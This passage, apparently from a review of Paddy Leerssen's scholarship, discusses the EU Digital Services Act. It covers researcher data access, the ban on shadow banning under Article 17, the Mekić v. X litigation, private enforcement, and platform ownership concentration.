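Leerssen has both advised on these rules and assessed them as a scholar. His advisory role is relevant to his judgments of how well they work, although he has not become their defender. The Commission published its draft in October 2024, after his advisory work had ended, and he was one of three presenters at an Observatory workshop on it the next month. Several speakers there singled out the rules on disputes, under which only platforms could start mediation and they also chose the mediator. Albert does not say which speakers made this point, but Leerssen repeated it in a 2025 report he co-wrote with Albert.

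### First experiences

Albert and Leerssen's *Workshop Report* describes a meeting on 28 March 2025 at which researchers prepared their first applications for non-public data. Their proposed projects included studies of shadow bans and undisclosed political influence campaigns. Nearly all the researchers had difficulty specifying the data they needed because they did not know what the platforms held. One suggestion was to start with an exploratory request and refine later ones, as journalists do under freedom of information laws.

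Participants also worried about secure environments run by the platforms. Some had used them for public data and found them so restrictive that they questioned whether access was worth the effort. Another concern was independence, since a proposal that matches a regulator's priorities may seem more likely to succeed. Regulators are supposed to treat all valid applications equally, but Albert and Leerssen expect politics to influence practice.

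The Commission adopted the delegated act on 2 July 2025. It requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data and supply documentation that explains them. Researchers may request data that the catalogues leave out. Seiling and colleagues point out that these rules reduce the information gap but do not address some criticisms of the draft.

Their paper also covers the first year of access to public data, which platforms have had to provide since February 2024. Some researchers got data from X, TikTok and Meta. Others reported that platforms rejected them for living outside the EU, which is not a legal ground for rejection, or kept asking them to narrow their projects. Snap's application form had 8 questions and Meta's had 55. Researchers who obtained data found errors in it by comparing it with scraped data, which supports Leerssen's argument that official access needs an independent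 check. These reports don't show how often applications fail.

Applications for non-public data opened on 29 October 2025. Decisions were due within 80 working days, so the first deadlines fell around the end of February 2026, weeks before the Observatory's webinar on data access requests on 20 March. Coimisiún na Meán expected a high volume of applications, but its guidance does not give the number of applications or decisions. Its earlier *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) gives some idea of who was interested: 82% of respondents worked at universities and 12% at NGOs, and 27% of the organisations were outside the EU. Refusals may be especially hard to count because the draft act provided for publishing details only of successful applications. Albert and Leerssen therefore advised researchers to publicise rejections themselves.

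The Commission has begun to enforce access to public data. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025 for three breaches of the DSA, including obstructing researchers. X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping, and its application process created unnecessary barriers. The decision comes close to the protection Leerssen wanted in 2021, because it treats a contractual ban on scraping as a possible breach of the law. But it helps only researchers who meet the conditions of Article 40(12), and the EU courts have the final say on what that article means.

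In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. None of these three cases tests the procedure for non-public data.

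## Shadow bans, lawsuits and platform owners

In his 2015 article on social networks, Leerssen wrote about outright blocking and banning. *An end to shadow banning?* (2023), which is also a chapter of his dissertation, is about penalties that users may never discover, such as hidden restrictions on their posts. Researchers' access to data does not help an individual user find out about these restrictions.

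"Shadow ban" originally meant that a suspended user of a web forum could apparently still post, but nobody else saw the posts. Today people mostly use the term for milder measures, such as delisting, where the platform leaves a post or account out of search results or recommendations, and demotion, where it ranks a post lower. Donald Trump accused platforms of shadow banning conservatives in 2018, without evidence, and sex workers, LGBT+ users and climate activists have made similar complaints. According to Leerssen, the user cannot detect the sanction in either the old or the new sense of the term. He considers this worse than a sanction without an explanation, because people can at least protest against a penalty they know about.

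### Why users cannot tell

Users can check whether their post has been deleted by logging out or asking a friend to look for it. Demotion is harder to detect because the post still gets some views. If its audience shrinks, the platform may have demoted it, but followers may also have lost interest, or the platform may have changed its ranking for everybody. Checking a friend's feed doesn't help much because feeds are personalised. Most platforms show uploaders only total views and reactions, with little information about where the system recommended a post.

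Researchers can detect drastic restrictions by using bots or volunteers to collect rankings on a large scale. Delisting is easier to detect, because a search either finds an account or does not. The website Shadowban.eu ran such searches automatically for Twitter accounts. There is no equally simple test for a gradual demotion.

Leerssen uses a study of YouTube by Robyn Caplan and Tarleton Gillespie to show the effects notice can have. Creators usually could not tell which of their videos YouTube had barred from earning advertising money, because their payment statements gave no figures for individual videos. In 2018 YouTube began disclosing the status of each video. Creators then criticised its decisions as inconsistent and discriminatory, and some switched to other platforms or to direct donations.

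### A ban with narrow exceptions

Article 14 of the DSA requires the moderation rules in a platform's terms to cover demotion too, and the platform must apply them in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". Leerssen expects this to help only modestly, because few users read terms and conditions. Moderators and software also apply the rules at a speed that leaves room for many errors, and users cannot appeal against errors they do not know about.

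Article 17 addresses that problem by requiring platforms to give a statement of reasons to users whose content they restrict. The statement must name the measure, the rule and facts behind it, any use of automation, and the ways to appeal. Because the article explicitly covers demotion, Leerssen reads it as a general ban on shadow banning. He reasons that if a shadow ban is a sanction without notice, a duty to give notice of every sanction forbids it. The term appears only in the DSA's preamble, in the old sense of a secret suspension, but he thinks this makes no legal difference.

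The main exception is for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means advertising spam. It does not cover political spam or accurate commercial spam. Leerssen finds the exception somewhat too rigid, because a new account with no followers has the same rights as a long-standing user, even though spammers constantly open new accounts. He notes that an earlier EU regulation, on platforms' business users, lets platforms withhold reasons from repeat offenders. He also suggests separating notice from explanation and appeal, so that users would at least learn that the platform had restricted them when a full explanation would cost or reveal too much.

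### Demoted or merely ranked?

It is much harder to tell whether a post has been demoted than whether it has been removed, because every ranking puts some items below others and there is no neutral order to compare it with. Several scholars have concluded that the law can hardly regulate demotion, since nobody has a right to a particular level of visibility.

Leerssen looks for a baseline inside the software. Facebook says its feed system first scores candidate posts for relevance, which mostly means expected engagement. Its "integrity processes" then lower the scores of posts they classify as, for example, spam or close to breaking the rules. Leerssen treats the engagement score as ordinary ranking and the later reduction as a demotion, which requires notice under Article 17. Platforms should therefore be able to tell users whether they have demoted a post. They could only roughly estimate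 how much reach it lost, because a post's early audience affects how far it spreads later.

Leerssen himself gives a counterexample to this definition. In 2016 Facebook added reactions such as "Haha" and "Angry" and at first counted them for more than a Like. It later found that "Angry" reactions correlated with disinformation and low-quality content, and reduced their weight to zero. This suppressed a type of content without lowering any post's score after the fact, so under Leerssen's definition Facebook would not have to notify anyone. He argues that individual demotions still deserve special safeguards because a platform can target them precisely at particular content or opinions.

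The definition works best when a platform keeps scoring separate from rule enforcement, as Facebook says it does. If one model predicted both engagement and compliance, there would be no earlier score to compare the result with. Leerssen warns that Article 17 might encourage platforms to move controversial measures out of what the law counts as moderation. He wants regulators to inspect ranking systems independently, and he wants platforms to give uploaders detailed traffic data to help them detect secret demotions. The University of Amsterdam lists two briefings he gave to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's content decisions. The first, in March 2024, was on demotion, and the second, in April 2026, was on demotion and shadow banning.

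### The case for secrecy

Platforms defend secret sanctions as a security measure. A spammer who learns of a restriction can open a new account or vary the posts until they get through. Leerssen accepts that persistent spammers are a real concern. But he points out that outsiders cannot check how much secrecy helps, and that platforms have another reason to want it, which is to avoid bad press. He thinks the DSA rightly makes platforms demonstrate the need for secrecy in public. If lawmakers later allow more of it, they will at least have decided openly.

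Critics fear that the DSA takes a useful tool away from platforms. Techdirt, an American technology blog, argued in response to a Dutch judgment that platforms can no longer shadow ban anyone if they have to announce it, and that announcing it only invites trolls to complain. The restricted user in that case was not a troll. Techdirt shares Leerssen's view of what Article 17 does, but disagrees about whether it is a good idea.

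### Mekić against X

The case before the Amsterdam District Court (2024) concerned Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist with more than 20,000 followers and a paid X account. On 11 October 2023 he posted criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. X's automated system flagged the post as possible child exploitation. X then kept his account out of search suggestions, and his posts out of search results and the timelines of people who did not follow him. Mekić found out two days later from other users. X answered his emails with a generic automated reply. In January 2024 X's lawyers confirmed the restriction and told him that the post had broken no rule.

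Mekić sued without a lawyer, using a European procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000. On 5 July 2024 the court ruled largely in his favour:

- **Contract.** X's terms allowed it to withdraw paid services at any time and for any reason. The court found this unfair to consumers and held that X had breached its contract. It awarded Mekić the $1.87 he had claimed, the subscription fee for the period of the restriction.
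- **Article 17.** X argued that it had restricted an account, not "specific information". The court answered that hiding an account also hides its posts. It also rejected X's argument that giving reasons was disproportionate on a platform of its size, and found that X's messages to Mekić fell short of what Article 17 requires.
- **Contact.** The court ordered X to give Mekić a proper point of contact, as Article 12 requires, or pay €100 a day up to €100,000.

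The court refused, however, to declare that X had acted unlawfully by breaching Article 17. Mekić now knew the reasons and had not claimed any harm from the breach, so in the court's view he no longer had an interest in the declaration. The court also refused, on much the same grounds, to order a new statement of reasons. X said at the hearing that the small claims procedure allowed no appeal.

Leerssen wrote a Dutch case note, *Shadow banning op X* (2024), and an English version, *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (2024). To his knowledge, the case produced the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the DSA. Calling it an award under the DSA is generous, because the court awarded the money for breach of contract. As Leerssen notes, the court did not decide whether a user can get damages for secrecy alone. Larger sums are possible under other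 laws. A Belgian court awarded the politician Tom Vandendriessche €27,279.03 under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for undisclosed restrictions by Meta.

Mekić's case was also unusually easy to prove, because anyone could test the delisting with a search and X admitted it. Leerssen expects users who suspect a subtler demotion to struggle to prove it in court and to need help from regulators, auditors and researchers with access to platforms' data. He also saw serious non-compliance with Article 17 across the major platforms.

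### X's secrecy argument on appeal

In a parallel case under the GDPR, Mekić demanded the data X held about him. A day before the DSA ruling, the court ordered X to provide the data, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The order covered notes from Guano, which the law firm Pinsent Masons describes as X's system for tracking monitoring actions on an account. X blacked out large parts of the notes and appealed, arguing, among other things, that abusers could use such data to work out how its detection systems operate.

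Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš responded in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (2025), an unpaid expert opinion for the appeal. They argued that the Guano notes record the results of moderation and do not reveal how the system detects violations. In their view, no abuser would be surprised that X monitors the Dutch word for child pornography, which Mekić's post contained. They added that spammers can already test for many sanctions, and that Article 17 entitles users to much of the same information.

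The three also cited X's own figures for the Netherlands to show that criminal law plays a small part in its moderation. In the six months to March 2025, X took 1,506 measures on legal grounds and 4,532,028 under its own terms. But about 97% of the measures under its terms concerned platform manipulation and spam, where the argument for secrecy is strongest.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026, after reading the uncensored notes. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the court rejected most of X's objections because the company described only general risks. It let X withhold employees' names, and also the exact times of automated actions because bots might exploit knowledge of how fast the system reacts. The court did not entirely follow Leerssen and his co-authors, who had seen no obstacle to full disclosure. The ruling concerns one person's data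 under the GDPR and does not interpret Article 17. Still, it made a platform explain exactly what harm disclosure would cause, as Leerssen had asked for in 2023.

### Who can sue, and for what

Mekić had a contract with X and a restriction he could point to. Leerssen, van Duin and van Hoboken's *Private Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) examines how far lawsuits could go beyond such cases. Their related report, *Pathways to Private Enforcement of the Digital Services Act*, discusses individuals, NGOs and consumer groups as claimants. The article concentrates on three provisions:

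| Provision | What it requires | What a claimant could challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Clear moderation rules, and fair application of them | An arbitrary restriction, or terms that ignore users' fundamental rights |
| Article 25 | No interfaces that deceive or manipulate users | A design that pushes users towards a choice |
| Article 35 | Measures by very large platforms against systemic risks | A failure to reduce a risk such as harm to minors |

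The article connects these duties to contract and tort claims. In a contract claim, a user argues that the platform broke their agreement or relied on an unfair term. In a tort claim, which does not require a contract, the claimant argues that the platform broke a legal duty and caused harm. National courts mostly apply their own procedural rules to such claims, as long as they keep EU rights effective in practice, so the same complaint could have different outcomes in two member states.

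Article 14 is the easiest to use in an ordinary lawsuit, because it concerns how a platform treats a particular user. It may also bring fundamental rights into disputes between users and private companies. *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation* supports that reading in principle, provided courts and platforms work out what the rights require in practice. Article 35 is harder to use because it lets platforms choose which measures to take and protects society at large, so a single claimant may struggle to show that a missing measure caused their own loss.

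Organisations can avoid part of this problem by suing on behalf of a wider group. In October 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom won an order against Meta over users' choice of timeline on Facebook and Instagram. Baneke, Mandrescu and Wolters (2025) call it the first successful collective civil claim under the DSA in the Netherlands. The government told the Dutch House of Representatives that the judge had applied existing DSA rules, not a stricter Dutch standard. Meta appealed but still had until 31 December to comply or pay penalties. Bits of Freedom also appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave its judgment in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) on 10 March.

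Such claims need money and expertise. *Opportunities and difficulties for strategic litigation to advance digital rights* lists resources, standing (who may sue) and jurisdiction over foreign companies among the main barriers. To help possible claimants, Leerssen organised a workshop on DSA litigation with the campaign network People vs Big Tech in September 2025 and spoke at a Euroconsumers training session the next month.

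Lawsuits can also make a regulator less likely to act. The Authority for Consumers and Markets rejected Mekić's request for enforcement against X in March 2025. In response to parliamentary questions about this, State Secretary van Bruggen (2026) explained in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* that the regulator may consider a pending civil case when it sets priorities. This complicates Leerssen's hope that regulators will extend individual victories to all users.

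### Who controls a platform

The DSA's duties apply to a platform regardless of who owns it. In *From Murdoch to Musk* (2025), Leerssen argues that scholars of content moderation have paid too little attention to owners. He developed the argument in his February 2026 keynote and published a shortened version as *Shareholder Control and the New Politics of Platform Regulation*.

He distinguishes two kinds of concentration. A market is concentrated when few companies compete in it, which is the usual concern of competition law. A company is concentrated when one person or a few people control it. The two do not have to go together. Microsoft is enormous, but no individual shareholder can dictate its policy, whereas one person can control a much smaller network. Leerssen gives the following picture, and warns that the figures for X and TikTok may be out of date:

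| Company | Ownership and control |
|---|---|
| Apple, Microsoft | Dispersed; only asset managers hold more than 6% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg has about 13.5% of the shares but 61% of the votes |
| Alphabet | The founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin share control but left their executive posts in 2019 |
| ByteDance (TikTok) | About 60% institutional investors, 20% founders, 20% employees |
| X | Elon Musk appears to have sole control; nearly a hundred others helped finance the purchase, but the size of their stakes is unknown |
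| TikTok's US venture | Shared between ByteDance, the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX, and others; Larry Ellison's stake is 15% |

Zuckerberg's position depends on a dual-class structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others. He owes legal duties to the other shareholders, but they have little power to remove him.

TikTok's US venture, agreed in January 2026, is a different case. Ellison, a billionaire ally of Donald Trump, cannot control it with a 15% stake. But the venture exists because the US government threatened to ban TikTok, and Leerssen argues that its dependence on government approval could give Trump's allies more influence than their shares alone would. He contrasts this with Europe: "while the EU writes laws, the US buys shares".

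### Politics before profit

Leerssen borrows an explanation from research on news media by Rodney Benson and colleagues. When ownership is dispersed, investors mostly want profit and leave managers alone as long as they get it. A controlling owner can pursue political goals even at a financial loss, which Leerssen calls political instrumentalism.

X is his clearest example. Musk said he had not bought Twitter to make money, and by some estimates the company has lost at least half its value since. He restored the account of the Holocaust denier Nick Fuentes, banned journalists who had reported on the tracking of his private jet, and had the algorithm boost his own posts. The changes that favoured Musk personally are better evidence of a political motive than the fall in value, which bad business decisions could also explain. Magalhães (2024), in *Musk Reinvented Platform Power. We Should Take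 Heed*, likewise describes the takeover as intensely political.

Meta's case is harder to interpret. According to whistleblowers, Zuckerberg at first left most moderation questions to professional staff and later became more assertive. In January 2025 he announced that Meta would drop professional fact-checking, allow more kinds of hateful speech and work with Trump against foreign regulation. This could be the personal choice of an owner whom nobody can remove. But Alphabet and LinkedIn also abandoned their fact-checking commitments under the EU's code on disinformation, and LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder, so a company evidently does not need a dominant owner to retreat from fact-checking. Leerssen leaves open whether Zuckerberg responded to the same political pressure as the other companies or made it easier for them to follow. He calls for research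 that compares companies with different ownership structures.

### What Europe could do about owners

Leerssen takes his proposals from media law, which has dealt with powerful owners for much longer. They range from a modest disclosure rule to splitting off European versions of American platforms. He describes the more ambitious ones as ideas for further research and debate.

The European Media Freedom Act requires member states to make media ownership transparent, and Leerssen wants similar rules for major platforms. Such rules would be useful for X, whose investors became known only through litigation in the US, but would reveal little new about Meta, where Zuckerberg's control is already public.

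The same act protects editors' decisions from interference by media owners. Leerssen suggests that platform executives could write the moderation rules while professional staff, protected from interference, apply them to individual cases. He sees partial precedents in Meta's Oversight Board and in Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, which Musk disbanded. This separation could stop an owner from banning a particular journalist, but it would not have stopped Zuckerberg's changes of January 2025, because he changed the rules themselves.

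France caps non-EU ownership of French-language newspapers at 20%. Leerssen asks whether Europe needs similar limits for social media, and perhaps a "TikTok EU" or even an "Instagram EU". He suggests public ownership at arm's length from government, or ownership by non-profit foundations, rather than replacing American oligarchs with European ones.

The comparison with newspapers has limits. Ricketson and Dodd (2024), in *Murdoch to Musk*, argue that Musk is unlike earlier media moguls and often operates beyond the reach of regulators. This makes it less certain that rules written for press owners would restrain him. A forced sale would also give European governments the kind of power that worries Leerssen in the TikTok deal. A government that decides who may own a platform can favour owners who share its politics. Public or non-profit ownership might reduce that danger after the sale, but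 a government would still have to approve the buyer.
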